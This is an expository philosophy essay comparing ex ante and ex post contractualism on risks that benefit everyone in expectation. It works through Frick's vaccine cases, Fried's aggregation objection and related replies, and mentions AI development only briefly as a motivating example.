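# Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism on Risks That Benefit Everyone in Expectation

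## Contractualism and the two ways of judging a risk

Contractualism is a theory of right and wrong that the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon set out most fully in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). It holds that an act is right only if principles that no one could reasonably reject permit it. On this theory, to act rightly is to act in a way that one could justify to each affected person individually. This is easiest to apply when we know beforehand what an act will do to whom. Usually we don't know. We expose people to a risk, and it turns out badly for some of them. Contractualists disagree about whether we must then justify to each person the chances we gave her or the harm she went on to suffer.

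The disagreement matters for anyone building a technology that might kill on a large scale, which may include developers of advanced artificial intelligence. Suppose a developer's work exposes everyone to some chance of death, but everyone would share in gains large enough to improve each person's prospects overall. May the developer go ahead because each person had reason beforehand to welcome the gamble, or must it also be able to justify its decision to the people who die? It is hard to establish whether AI development does improve each person's prospects, but the moral question remains even if it does.

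### Complaints, and the ban on adding them up

According to Scanlon's full formula, an act is wrong if it would be disallowed by any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject as a basis for informed and unforced general agreement (quoted in Elizabeth Ashford and Tim Mulgan, *Contractualism*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). If a principle burdens me, I have an objection to it. But if every alternative would burden somebody else much more, it would be unreasonable of me to insist on my objection. Contractualists call this the Greater Burden Principle. Suikkanen (2019) explains in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* that, on this principle, no one can reasonably reject a principle when there are more serious personal objections to every alternative.

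A complaint is one person's objection to an option, and its strength is how much she stands to lose under that option compared with an alternative. (Scanlon also allows other kinds of objection, for instance to a principle that assigns burdens by race, but in the literature on risk the losses at issue are mostly life and health.) A person can complain only on her own behalf, so she can't cite what happens to other people or the total amount of happiness in the world. We compare complaints in pairs, one person's against another's, without counting how many people have each. Together these restrictions give the strongest-complaint rule, under which we find the strongest single complaint against each option and choose the option for which that complaint is weakest.

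Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, illustrates the rule with a case he calls Death versus Headaches. Ann will die of an illness unless we help her, but the same help could instead spare many other people one mild headache each. Ann's complaint against being left to die is the loss of her life, while the strongest complaint anyone could make against our saving her is one headache. So we should save Ann, however many headaches we could prevent instead. A utilitarian, who wants the largest total of well-being, would let Ann die if there were enough headaches to outweigh her life.

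Contractualists forbid aggregation, which means adding up many people's smaller gains or losses until they outweigh one person's larger loss. In Scanlon's example, a television engineer named Jones is lying in a transmitter room, suffering very painful electric shocks. We can rescue him only by cutting the signal for about fifteen minutes during a World Cup match with millions of viewers. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, considers it obvious that we should cut the signal, and most readers will agree.

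The ban is based on the separateness of persons, the idea that a gain to one person does not make up for a loss to another in the way that a later gain may make up for an earlier loss within a single life. Critics of utilitarianism hold that it ignores this separateness by summing benefits and burdens as if they all fell to one person. Contractualists hope to respect it by weighing each person's complaint individually.

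### Prospects and outcomes

In Ann's case we know who will suffer what, but we rarely know this. Fried (2015) observes in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that even someone who points a gun at another person's head and pulls the trigger is not certain to do harm, since the gun might misfire or might not be loaded. A contractualist could apply the theory only to harms that are certain and leave risk to the utilitarians, but then it would cover almost no cases. She therefore needs to measure the strength of a person's complaint against a risk, and there are two ways to do this.

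On the ex ante view, a person's complaint against an act depends on her prospect before the act, meaning the possible outcomes for her and their probabilities. We find the complaint's strength by multiplying each possible loss by its probability and adding the results, and we treat possible gains the same way. A one-in-a-thousand risk of death therefore gives her a complaint a thousandth as strong as a complaint against certain death.

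On the ex ante view, people know everything about themselves, including their age, their state of health and how exposed they are to the danger, except how the risk will turn out. This differs from John Rawls's better-known "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose principles without knowing who they are. The difference has practical effects, because a person who knows that she in particular is in danger has a strong ex ante complaint, while behind the veil she would not know that the danger was hers.

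On the ex post view ("from after"), a person's complaint depends on what she suffers in the outcome. Despite the name, ex post contractualists, like ex ante ones, ask whether an act is permissible before anyone performs it. Fried explains the difference by saying that ex post contractualists allow each person to peek ahead and see how she will fare. Nobody can really do this, but we can often foresee the pattern of outcomes, for example that some people will die, though not which people. An ex post contractualist takes the position of those people and counts their complaint in full.

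Versions of the ex post view differ on cases where it is uncertain whether anyone will be harmed. Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, defines the view as one that never discounts a harm for its improbability. Sophia Reibetanz Moreau, an early defender of the ex post view, gives victims their full complaint only when it is certain that there will be a victim. Steuwer, who does not hold the ex post view, thinks its adherents should discount the complaint of whoever turns out worst off by the chance that nobody is harmed. On his proposal, if there is an even chance that someone will die and otherwise everyone will be fine, the strongest complaint is half as strong as a complaint against certain death, however small the risk to each individual.

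Scanlon began on the ex post side, for a reason he gave in a 1982 essay that Fried quotes. He argued that even if a self-interested person would choose a principle when she had an equal chance of being anybody, it doesn't follow that no one could reasonably reject it. The people who fare worst under the principle may fare extremely badly, and there may be an alternative under which nobody fares nearly as badly. Those people seem to have good grounds for complaint, and the fairness of the odds does not obviously remove those grounds.

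He has since changed his mind, and he credited a draft by Johann Frick, the philosopher who has done most to develop the ex ante view. Others have moved too. Fried wrote, in an article first published in 2012, that most contractualists of Scanlon's school took the ex post view, whereas Ashford and Mulgan report that most now prefer the ex ante view or a hybrid of the two. But Michael Otsuka and Rüger have both defended the ex post view since Scanlon changed his mind, and Zameska, who works within that view, still described the choice between the two as a major debate in December 2025.

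### The vaccine cases

Frick's *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) contains the example that most later writers return to. A virus will kill one million young children if we do nothing. We can produce only one kind of vaccine, and every child will get it. Frick compares the vaccines in two separate cases, while Rüger compares all three together, which makes the verdicts easier to see.

- Vaccine 1 is certain to save every child's life, but the virus will permanently paralyse one of each child's legs.
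- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1 percent chance that the vaccine does nothing, in which case the child dies. The outcomes for different children are independent of one another.
- Vaccine 3 is certain to save 999,000 children unharmed. It is also certain to fail the other 1,000, who have a particular genotype, and we know who they are.

Frick calls the children who would die under Vaccine 2 the luckless and those who would die under Vaccine 3 the doomed. The doomed are identified victims, because we know beforehand who will be harmed. The luckless are unidentified, because we are almost certain that some children will die but don't know which. The chance that all one million children survive Vaccine 2 is 0.999 to the power of one million, which is less than 1 in 10^430. For this case, then, it makes no difference whether an ex post contractualist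 discounts for the possibility that nobody dies.

To compare the complaints, Rüger assigns a value of 10 to a life in full health, 8 to life with one paralysed leg, and 0 to death. The figures are arbitrary, but any plausible ones give the same ranking of complaints.

Take Vaccines 1 and 3 first. There is no uncertainty here, so the two views agree. Under Vaccine 3 a doomed child gets 0 where she could have had 8, a complaint of 8. Under Vaccine 1 each of the other children gets 8 where she could have had 10, a complaint of 2. We should choose Vaccine 1. (It is tempting to say that the doomed child loses a whole healthy life, but the alternative on the table for her was life with a paralysed leg. Rüger thinks Frick overlooked this. It weakens her complaint without changing the result.)

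The two views disagree about Vaccines 1 and 2. Each child's prospect is worth 0.999 × 10, or 9.99, under Vaccine 2 and a certain 8 under Vaccine 1. On the ex ante view, each child has a complaint of 1.99 against Vaccine 1 and nobody has a complaint against Vaccine 2, so we should produce Vaccine 2. An ex post contractualist considers the roughly one thousand children who will die under Vaccine 2 but would have lived under Vaccine 1. Each of them has a complaint of 8, which outweighs the complaint of 2 that any survivor could make over a leg under Vaccine 1, so on this view we should produce Vaccine 1.

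That leaves Vaccines 2 and 3. About a thousand children die under either one, and on the ex post view the strongest complaint against each is that of a child who dies, so neither is preferable. The ex ante view strongly favors Vaccine 2. A child who is certain to die under Vaccine 3 loses 9.99 in expectation if it is chosen over Vaccine 2, while a child who is safe under Vaccine 3 loses only 0.01 in expectation if Vaccine 2 is chosen instead.

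| Vaccine | Ex ante view | Ex post view |
|---|---|---|
| 1: every child lives, each with one paralysed leg | Second. Each child is certain to lose the use of a leg, a larger expected loss than a 0.1 percent risk of death. | First. No child ends up with anything worse than a paralysed leg. |
| 2: each child runs an independent 0.1 percent risk of death | First. It gives every child a better prospect than Vaccine 1, and no child faces a large risk. | Joint last. About 1,000 children die, and their complaints count in full. |
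| 3: 1,000 identified children are certain to die | Last. The doomed children's complaints are against certain death, so there is no improbability to discount. | Joint last. 1,000 children die, and it does not matter that we know their names. |

A utilitarian would give a third ranking, with Vaccines 2 and 3 tied for first, since each has an expected total of 9.99 million on Rüger's scale, compared with 8 million for Vaccine 1. The ex ante view therefore differs from utilitarianism, at least in this case, because it ranks one of those two vaccines first and the other last.

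Frick's intuition is that we should produce Vaccine 2, and he defends it with an argument about what one would choose for a single child. He also thinks that treating Vaccines 2 and 3 as tied ex post ignores a moral difference between knowing that someone will die and knowing of a particular person that they will die. Rüger rejects the single-child argument, though he admits he finds it very seductive, and he doubts that the difference between the two kinds of knowledge matters as much as Frick thinks.

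Changing the risk of Vaccine 2 creates problems for both views. If it were a hundred times lower, at one in 100,000 for each child, we should expect about ten deaths. The chance of at least one death would still be above 99.99 percent, so an ex post contractualist would still have to prefer paralysing a million children in one leg, which is very hard to accept. The ex ante view has trouble with higher risks. If life with a paralysed leg is worth 8, it favours Vaccine 2 until each child's risk of death reaches one in five, which means accepting close to 200,000 expected deaths. That threshold depends on an invented scale, and would be one in twenty if life with a paralysed leg were worth 9.5. Still, on the ex ante view, no number of expected deaths by itself counts against a policy that is a good gamble for each child.

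### Risks whose bearers also gain

Vaccines 2 and 3 are two different kinds of risky policy. Under Vaccine 3, some children bear the entire burden and others get the benefit. Under Vaccine 2, the children who run the risk are the same ones who gain from it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ashford and Mulgan draw the same contrast with two everyday activities.

Bob lives in a large city, drives to work and buys goods that other people deliver by road. A driver who has done nothing wrong hits and kills him while he is walking his dog. Jeb is an Amish farmer who wants nothing to do with modern life and lives under a flight path that nobody consulted him about. Falling debris from an aeroplane kills him. Both men have a strong ex post complaint, but only Jeb has a clear ex ante one, since air travel exposed him to a small risk of death and gave him nothing in return. Bob could well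 have judged in advance that his prospects were better in a city with cars.

The line between the two men is less firm than it looks. Jeb gains nothing from a principle that permits flying, but he does gain from a broader principle that lets people pursue their own ways of life even when this puts small risks on others, because his own way of life depends on it. Ashford and Mulgan think this is the better reply for a contractualist to make to him. But then whether everyone gains from a risk depends partly on how broadly we describe the principle. It also depends on the alternative. Each child gains from Vaccine 2 compared with Vaccine 1, but would lose from it compared with a vaccine that saved everyone unharmed.

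A verdict that a risk is permissible also doesn't settle what we owe afterwards to the people it harms. Fried sets this aside as a separate question. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, takes it up for people who, through no fault of their own, suffer severe harm from risky but socially beneficial activities. One could think both that we may produce Vaccine 2 and that we owe a great deal to the parents of the unlucky children.

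A developer whose technology really improved every person's prospects would be imposing a risk like the one in Bob's case, not Jeb's. A contractualist can object to the risk in Jeb's case on either the ex ante or the ex post view. In Bob's case and the developer's, no one has an ex ante complaint, so any contractualist objection has to come from the people who would die if the risk came about.

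## Fried's objection that risk forces contractualists to count numbers

If the people who would die from a risk can object as strongly as if their deaths had been certain, it is hard to see how any risky activity could be permissible. But if their objections are discounted by the probability of death, contractualists seem to be just adding up costs and benefits. Fried argues that contractualists have found no stable position in between, and so have no workable alternative to aggregation for most of the ways in which we harm each other.

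Fried restricts the argument to activities that are useful but may injure or kill somebody, such as driving, building and vaccinating. Crime is an easy case, since we lose nothing we care about by forbidding it. She also compares only contractualists' decisions, not their reasons, with those of cost-benefit analysts. If contractualists permit exactly what a cost-benefit analyst would, she counts that as a failure to find an alternative, even if they have a better explanation of why it is permissible.

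### The argument

1. Contractualists promise a way of deciding when we may harm people that does not add up gains and losses across different people.
2. Almost all the harm we do to each other without wanting to comes from acts that were only risky when we did them.
3. If a person may object to a risk at the full strength of the harm she will suffer, someone can reasonably reject almost every useful activity.
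4. If she may object only to her chance of suffering it, contractualists will usually permit whatever has the best expected total, including policies that give many people a small gain and kill a few.
5. If contractualists take complaints at full strength only when the harm is certain, they have something distinctive to say about only a few unusual cases.

The second premise rests on Fried's point about the gun that might misfire. Standard examples, such as Jones in the transmitter room, make risk look rarer than it is because philosophers fix the outcomes in advance.

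Suppose someone learns in advance that she will die in the construction of a new bridge. If her complaint counts at full strength and the strongest complaint wins, she can reject any principle that lets us build it, because nobody else would lose as much without the bridge as she would lose with it. Fried asks how many of us would volunteer for certain death so that our fellow citizens could avoid chicken pox. She calls the result "moral gridlock", a term she borrows from John Broome. In *Nonconsequentialist Precaution*, a reply to Fried, Morgan-Knapp (2015) agrees that this version of contractualism would forbid nearly everything. Even going to sleep carries some risk to others, since a telemarketer whose call you miss might go home early and be struck by lightning on the way.

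Contractualists ought to find this embarrassing, because many of them chose the theory over utilitarianism partly to escape extreme demands. Ashford (2003) argues in *The demandingness of Scanlon’s contractualism* that they don't escape them. She thinks contractualist duties to help people in need are currently about as demanding as utilitarian ones. In a better world, a plausible utilitarianism would ask much less of us, while contractualism would remain exceedingly demanding in any state of the world we could realistically bring about. The difference comes from the ban on aggregation. As a society gets safer, each further life costs more to save, and at some point a utilitarian will judge that the money does more good elsewhere. A contractualist who takes complaints at full strength must keep spending as long as one person still faces death and no other single person would lose as much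 by preventing it.

Discounting complaints removes the gridlock, but it also makes contractualism agree with utilitarianism when everyone faces the same gamble. Suppose a policy gives each of n people a benefit worth b and exposes each of them to a probability p of a loss worth L. Each person's expected gain is b − pL, and the expected total is n(b − pL). The total is positive exactly when each person's expected gain is, so an ex ante contractualist, who asks whether the policy is a good gamble for each person, will always agree with a utilitarian, who asks whether the total is positive. Fried allows that people differ in their circumstances and attitudes to risk, but thinks that in matters of bodily harm we seldom know enough about these differences to act on them.

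Many contractualists have tried to count numbers in some cases but not others, and Fried illustrates the result with two cases from the philosopher Frances Kamm. Kamm thinks a town may let its ambulances speed if this saves five patients for every pedestrian they kill. But it may not commit its drivers in advance to keep going when they see a particular pedestrian in the road, even if braking would cost five patients their lives. By then we know who will die, so Kamm gives that person's objection its full weight. Fried objects that a town hardly ever faces the choice in this form. It has to decide about speeding before anyone knows who will be in the road, and for that decision even Kamm counts the numbers. Fried calls the remaining cases a "luxury concession" to people who dislike aggregation, because the town will almost never have to let the five die.

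### A one-in-a-million risk

The conflict becomes sharper as the population grows. Fried imagines a flu vaccine that kills one in a million people who take it. The chance that at least one person dies is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is each person's risk and n is the number of people vaccinated.

| People vaccinated | Expected deaths | Chance that at least one person dies |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1 percent |
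| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5 percent |
| 1 million | 1 | 63 percent |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995 percent |

The figures assume that the risks to different people are independent. (If a bad batch would kill either everyone or no one, the chance of any deaths would stay at one in a million however many people took the vaccine.)

Suppose that without the vaccine everyone will get flu, and that a bout of flu is one ten-thousandth as bad as dying. The ex ante view strongly favours the vaccine for a village and a continent alike, since each person avoids a certain flu by accepting a risk only a hundredth as bad. An ex post contractualist who never discounts must withhold the vaccine from both.

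An ex post contractualist who accepts Steuwer's suggestion, and discounts the victim's complaint by the chance that there will be no victim, gets the stranger result that the verdict depends on the size of the population. In a village of 50 people the chance of a death is one in 20,000, so the strongest complaint against vaccinating is half as strong as a complaint about flu, and we may vaccinate. In a town of 1,000 the chance is one in 1,000, so the complaint is ten times as strong as a complaint about flu, and we must not vaccinate. The verdict changes at about 100 people, though each person's chances are the same in both places. A health officer could make it permissible to vaccinate the town by treating it as twenty separate villages, which suggests that something has gone wrong.

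Fried makes a similar point against James Lenman, a contractualist who thinks that governments should be more careful than individuals because their policies affect so many people that some deaths become an actuarial certainty. On her reading, Lenman might let each driver go 40 miles an hour through a city when asking what drivers owe to pedestrians, but set the limit at 25 when asking what the government should permit. Yet the same cars on the same streets will kill the same number of people whichever question we ask. "One in a million" and "ten in ten million" describe the same risk, and she is surely right that our duties should not depend on which description we use.

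### Scanlon's appeal to reasonable precautions

Scanlon saw the difficulty in 1998. He would cut the World Cup broadcast to rescue Jones, but he would also let a company build new transmission towers to improve viewers' picture, though some workers will probably suffer injuries as bad as Jones's. He requires that the workers agree to the risk and that the builders take adequate precautions, but he thinks forbidding the project altogether would be "too confining". He distinguishes the cases on the ground that the builders merely fail to prevent accidents, while anyone who left Jones where he was would be refusing to help a person who needs it.

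Fried replies by asking how much precaution is adequate, using an imagined stadium to make the question precise. Each year the stadium will give 100,000 people entertainment worth $100 each. If the city spends $1 million on safety during construction, it can expect four passers-by to die. If it spends $10 million, it can expect two deaths, and if it spends $50 billion, one. No amount of money brings the number to zero. If adequate precaution means doing everything that would help, nobody will ever build anything. If the city may stop at $10 million, it has decided that saving one more life is not worth another $49.99 billion, apparently by comparing the life with the total cost.

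Scanlon does suggest one way his standard differs from a cost-benefit analyst's. He thinks builders owe their workers the same level of safety on a single-family house as on a public bridge, however many people will benefit. But Fried points out that a cost-benefit analyst would agree, because once a project is worth doing, the right level of precaution depends only on what the next safety measure would cost and how much harm it would prevent.

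I don't think this shows that a contractualist has to set the level of spending by adding up complaints, because Fried leaves out how many people walk past the stadium, which matters on the ex ante view. Suppose a million do. Spending $10 million leaves each of them with a risk of one in 500,000, and spending the further $49.99 billion would reduce that risk by one in a million. Even if 100 million taxpayers shared the bill, each would pay about $500 to relieve each passer-by of a one-in-a-million risk. Few people would pay that much to remove such a risk to themselves. So the taxpayer has the stronger complaint, and the city may stop at $10 million without adding up the taxpayers' complaints.

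If only ten people walk past, the same money reduces each one's risk of death by one in ten, which matters far more to them than $500 does to a taxpayer, so the city must spend the money or not build there. A cost-benefit analyst would treat the two cases alike, since the price of saving a life is the same in both. Ex ante contractualists can therefore say what precautions are reasonable without relying on their opponents' view, though many people will balk at spending $50 billion to prevent one expected death.

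In 1998 Scanlon could not have used this defence, because he held that we should not discount a burden by the probability that anyone will bear it. He would have to compare $500 with a life however many people walked past. So he would have to spend the $50 billion, and then cancel the stadium because one passer-by would still die.

### Two uses of numbers

Ex ante contractualists and cost-benefit analysts do agree in the vaccine case, but a contractualist can still deny that she has aggregated in the sense she objects to. Health officials count deaths among ten million people to find out that each person's risk is one in a million. They can then explain to each person what she stands to gain and lose without mentioning anyone else. A utilitarian who leaves Jones in the transmitter room, by contrast, uses the size of the audience to outweigh Jones's pain and cannot point to anything Jones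 gains from it.

We can tell these uses of numbers apart by adding people while keeping each person's chances the same. An ex ante contractualist may give the vaccine whether ten thousand or ten million people take it. She will also rescue Jones however many viewers there are, whereas a utilitarian will abandon him once the audience is large enough.

Morgan-Knapp defends the agreement similarly. He imagines a regulator who allows a level of pollution that gives each of a million people a one-in-500,000 chance of fatal cancer, in return for industrial benefits that outweigh the risk for each of them. We should expect about two deaths. He says that contractualists set out to explain what is wrong with harming some people for the benefit of others. That concern doesn't arise when everyone benefits in expectation, so it is no surprise that they reach the same conclusion as consequentialists.

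Fried could accept most of this, since she is only asking whether the decisions differ. She also rejects a common argument that contractualists must take complaints at full strength because they care about real individuals with their own lives and circumstances. Jane is the same person when she agrees that in an emergency we should save five people rather than one, and when she discovers that she is the one. Concern for Jane as an individual is therefore no reason to consult her at one of these moments rather than the other. That seems right, but ex ante contractualists then need some other reason to choose the earlier moment. Frick has offered one, based on what we should choose for a single child.

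### Would the ex post view ban aviation?

Suikkanen, who defends a revised ex post view, concedes that existing versions give counterintuitive results about social risks. The usual example is flying. Over the years, aircraft will almost certainly fall on people on the ground, and no traveller loses as much by staying at home as those people lose by dying.

One defence is that banning flying would also cause deaths. Some people would die in crashes while driving long distances instead of flying, and some patients would die waiting for organs or medicines. They could object to a ban as strongly as people killed by falling debris can object to flying. Since the strongest complaints are equal, an ex post contractualist may use Scanlon's tie-breaking rule, which lets numbers decide between equally serious harms.

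This is a good argument about ambulances and air freight, and perhaps about aviation as a whole. But Fried warns that the tie-breaker is hard to limit to such cases. Almost any course of action might kill somebody, so if we ignore probabilities, every decision is a tie between deaths, and we break every tie by the numbers. If instead we count only deaths that we can confidently predict, the argument doesn't defend the stadium or a new route that serves only holidaymakers.

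An ex post contractualist might instead distinguish between a wrongful act and a wrongful decision. On this account, a pilot whose plane kills a farmer has wronged him, but decided reasonably given what she knew. That would let ordinary people get on with their lives, because any one driver or pilot is very unlikely to kill anyone. It helps much less with deciding whether to have an aviation industry at all, because the people who decide that know there will be deaths, and not knowing who will die doesn't excuse them. So the ex post view is most restrictive about large public decisions, where we most need a theory of risk.

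### Unequal risks

Fried accepts that contractualists have an alternative to aggregation when people can tell beforehand that they will do worse than others. Her example is a toxic waste dump that planners want to put near a poor community, which she calls Poorville, because it would reduce property values less there. The residents would bear most of the danger and get at best an ordinary share of the benefits. She thinks there is a good case for giving them a veto, but that contractualists would soon tire of vetoes, because so many large projects concentrate their burdens on somebody.

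Morgan-Knapp runs into the same difficulty. He expects to lose if gas companies are allowed to drill near his home, and thinks he could reasonably reject a principle that allows it. But if everyone in his position had a veto, there would be no large-scale energy extraction, which would be worse even for him. He considers judging whole systems of risky activities together, so that a person who loses from one activity may gain from another. Fried had already asked how that would work, since nobody has said which activities to include or over what period, and we can rarely identify in advance who will lose over a lifetime.

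But the strongest-complaint rule favors whoever would lose most, who is often someone on the other side, so it doesn't give every loser a veto. Jeb, the Amish farmer, faces a minute risk from falling debris, while someone whose family lives overseas would lose a great deal if nobody could fly. On the ex ante view her complaint is stronger, so the planes may fly, and we don't need to count the passengers.

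In Poorville the rule works the other way. Suppose the dump would give each of 500 residents a one-in-a-thousand chance of fatal cancer, and taking the waste to an empty site would cost a million other people $50 each. A resident has far more at stake than $50, so the rule requires using the empty site. A cost-benefit analyst would very probably choose Poorville, because the empty site would cost $50 million more and prevent half an expected death. The rule avoids both gridlock and aggregation here, but its verdict would be the same if 300 million people had to pay $50 each, or $15 billion in total. Fried doubts that contractualists would stand by their principles at that price, and some would not.

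So how much of her objection survives depends on how common such cases are. In the later *Can Contractualism Be Saved?*, she argues that ex ante contractualism works only for a small set of stylised cases that are rare outside philosophy. That seems too strong. People living near dumps, refineries and drilling sites often know that they are more exposed than others, and Fried herself says that such land-use disputes are frequent. Better medical and environmental data will also keep showing that some risks that look equal are unequal.

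The objection is strongest when everyone shares the risks and benefits equally. In these cases, ex post contractualists who want to permit the activities of ordinary life must count numbers at some point, and ex ante contractualists will permit whatever a cost-benefit analyst permits. The ex ante contractualist can still give each person a reason that concerns only her own prospects, but that reason has to be good enough for the people who die as a result.

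## Frick's argument that a risk in each person's interest is justified to each

The best-known argument that such a reason is good enough is in Frick's (2015) *Contractualism and Social Risk*. He begins with a case involving a single child, so that there is nobody else's loss to weigh, and argues that adding more children doesn't change what we should do.

### From one child to a million

Suppose the virus threatens only one child, Clara, and we have to choose between Vaccine 1, which will leave her with a paralysed leg, and Vaccine 2, which carries a 0.1 percent risk of death. A guardian who cared only about Clara would choose Vaccine 2, because on Rüger's scale Clara's prospect is worth 9.99 with Vaccine 2 and 8 with Vaccine 1. The guardian would make the same choice even if she thought a paralysed leg a slight loss, unless she valued life with one at more than 9.99.

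Rüger, who ends up rejecting the argument, sets it out sympathetically. In steps, it goes like this:

1. If Clara is the only child at risk, we should choose the vaccine that is better for her in expectation, which is Vaccine 2.
2. Giving Vaccine 2 to a million children amounts to a million gambles like Clara's, with the same odds and the same stakes.
3. No child's gamble gets any worse because other children are taking theirs.
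4. So our reason for giving Vaccine 2 to Clara is equally a reason for giving it to each of the million.
5. If we choose Vaccine 2, we can tell each child, however she fares, "When we had to choose, we did what was in your own best interest."
6. If we choose Vaccine 1, we can't say this to any child.
7. So Vaccine 2 is the only option that we can justify to every child, and contractualists should choose it.

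In the flu vaccine case, the health officials counted deaths only to learn each person's risk. Frick's subtitle, *How to Count the Numbers without Aggregating*, describes this method, and he never appeals to the total.

Nothing in the seven steps depends on vaccines or legs. Take any option that gives every person higher expected well-being than every other option does. If we consider any one of these people alone, we would choose that option for her, so we can tell each of them that we did what was best for her. This gives us the ex ante Pareto principle, on which we should choose such an option whenever there is one. (An option is Pareto-better than another, after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, if it is better for some people and worse for none. The version here requires a gain for everybody.)

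The principle also follows from the strongest-complaint rule if we measure complaints ex ante. When an option gives each person a better prospect than any alternative, nobody has a complaint against it, and everyone has a complaint against every other option.

The principle does not settle the choice between Vaccine 2 and Vaccine 3, because the 999,000 children whom Vaccine 3 is certain to save do slightly better than with Vaccine 2, at 10 instead of 9.99. To reject Vaccine 3, an ex ante contractualist has to compare complaints. The principle also does not require the risks to different people to be independent, although the argument for it starts from a case in which they are.

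### Two parallel arguments

Hare (2016), in *Should We Wish Well to All?*, also argues from what we may do for one person to what we may do for many. He criticises theories on which we should sometimes avoid doing what is expectedly best for everybody, including egalitarian views that judge the fairness of outcomes, and prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off. He reasons that we may act in one person's expected interests when she is the only person we are dealing with, and that many dealings with individuals can add up to a dealing with a group. So he thinks we may do what is expectedly best for everyone in the group. If Hare is right, opponents of Vaccine 2 can't escape this conclusion by giving up contractualism.

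Dougherty (2013), in *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*, uses a similar argument to raise a puzzle that he doesn't claim to solve. Most of us think it's wrong to cure a billion people's headaches if we could save someone's life instead. But we also think it's fine to expose a person to a tiny risk of death for a small benefit to her, as when we drive a friend to the airport so she doesn't have to take the subway. Dougherty argues that we can't hold both views.

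Dougherty imagines someone who has swallowed poison and will get a headache and then die unless we bring an antidote. One antidote is certain to save her life but won't help the headache. The other will save her life and cure the headache, except for a one-in-a-billion chance that it does nothing. If we may take that chance with her, it seems we may also take it with another patient tomorrow, and with every patient after that. Over a long enough run, it is nearly certain that about one patient in every billion will die while the rest are cured of their headaches. Dougherty then adds the premise that if it is wrong to bring about a pattern of benefits and deaths, it is also wrong to make that pattern nearly certain. It follows that we may cure 999,999,999 headaches rather than save a life, which most of us denied at the start.

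A utilitarian can accept the conclusion, but an ex post contractualist has to say that a risk that is permissible to take once becomes wrong if we take it often enough. Dougherty expects that Derek Parfit would have said the same, since Parfit thought we should not ignore a very small chance if we will take it a very large number of times.

Dougherty sees no reason to deny the premise about near-certainty, but an ex ante contractualist does. If we let someone die in order to cure other people's headaches, she can object that we sacrificed her for their sake. None of the poisoned patients can say this, because we exposed each of them to the risk to cure her own headache. The two policies may lead to the same number of deaths and cures, but on the ex ante view that doesn't settle whether they are equally wrong.

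### The luckless and the doomed

Frick makes this difference precise with a distinction that Rüger reports. If we choose Vaccine 2, we know that someone will die, whereas if we choose Vaccine 3, there is someone whom we know will die. The first can be true without the second, just as I can know that some ticket in a large lottery will win without knowing of any particular ticket that it will win.

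Frick thinks the distinction matters because justifications are owed to particular people. Under Vaccine 3, we would have to tell a child who will die that we chose a vaccine we knew would not work for her, when another would have saved her life. We could not tell her that this was in her interest. Under Vaccine 2, there is no such child when we choose. Some children still die, but the vaccine was a very good bet for each of them.

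Frick considers a vaccine that will fail children with a certain genotype, whom we could identify only with a very expensive test. He thinks we may vaccinate everyone without testing, as long as there are justifiable limits on what we should spend to find out more about each child. His distinction therefore depends on what we can reasonably be expected to know, and it can apply even when each child's outcome is already determined.

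Steuwer thinks this misreads contractualism. Contractualists ask whether an act is *justifiable* to each person, and they already idealise in doing so, for instance by considering complaints that nobody will ever raise. He sees no reason not to idealise away our ignorance of who has the genotype as well. A government could address a speech to "the person with the genetic predisposition", and it would be speaking to one particular person whom its policy is certain to kill. He thinks that knowing her name and date of birth would add nothing of moral importance.

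But Steuwer does keep a distinction between luckless and doomed people, on a different basis. He borrows John Broome's observation that when we allocate something scarce, someone who never had any chance of getting it has a bigger grievance than someone who had a fair chance and lost. So for Steuwer it matters whether a vaccine fails because of a random mutation or because of a gene the child already has, even if in both cases we can't tell in advance which children it will fail. A child whose vaccine fails because of a random mutation really could have survived, while the survival of a child with the gene was possible only as far as we knew.

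Steuwer's version makes the permissibility of a vaccine depend on a biological detail that may make no difference to anyone's expectations, and he admits that we often don't know which mechanism is at work. Frick's version lets us reach a verdict with the information we have, but it may lead us to treat a death that is already settled as a small risk spread over many people. Rüger's counterexamples are cases of this kind, in which a victim's fate is fixed but her identity is hidden.

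### Where the argument might fail

One could deny the first step, that we should always do what is best in expectation for a single child. A prioritarian might give extra weight to the worst thing that could happen to Clara. But to favour Vaccine 1, the prioritarian would have to count the gain from death to life with a paralysed leg as at least 99.9 percent of the gain from death to full health. That would make the use of a leg worth no more than a thousandth of a healthy life, which is hard to believe. The objection is more plausible at higher risks. If Vaccine 2 carried a 10 percent risk of death, it would still have the higher expected value, at 9 against 8, but the prioritarian could favour Vaccine 1 by counting the first gain as only 90 percent of the second. Many sensible guardians would choose Vaccine 1 in that case. The first step is therefore secure when the risk is small, but becomes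 much less so as the risk grows.

One could also resist the move from one child to many. Steuwer makes this harder by adding children one at a time. After we choose Vaccine 2 for Clara, we learn of a second child in the same position, whom we can treat at no extra cost. The children don't compete for anything, so it is hard to see why we should change our minds about either. The same is true of a third child and a fourth.

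An ex post contractualist who discounts for the chance that nobody dies must change her verdict once there are enough patients, as she did with the flu vaccine. On this view, we may give Vaccine 2 to 287 children, but with one more child we must paralyse one leg of each of them. Yet all 288 children would prefer Vaccine 2, and the extra child doesn't change the others' chances.

According to what Steuwer takes to be the best ex post reply, Clara's guardian chooses Vaccine 2 only because she is badly informed. Suppose the vaccine fails children with an undetectable gene. Then a fully informed guardian would refuse it for some of the million children. A single guardian of all the children would know this, without knowing which children they were. On this view, consent that people would give only out of ignorance shouldn't count for much, so the fact that every child's guardian would accept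 the gamble doesn't justify it.

The reply has some force, but it also applies to the case of one child. If Clara is the only patient, she too either has the gene or doesn't, and if she has it, a fully informed guardian would refuse Vaccine 2. Few of us would paralyse her leg for that reason. The ex post contractualist must therefore say that ignorance undermines consent only when the group is large enough for us to be confident that some child in it has the gene. The reply doesn't work if failures are random, because then guardians aren't ignorant of any fact about their child that determines whether the vaccine will work. Steuwer accepts the argument from the single case only for random risks of this kind.

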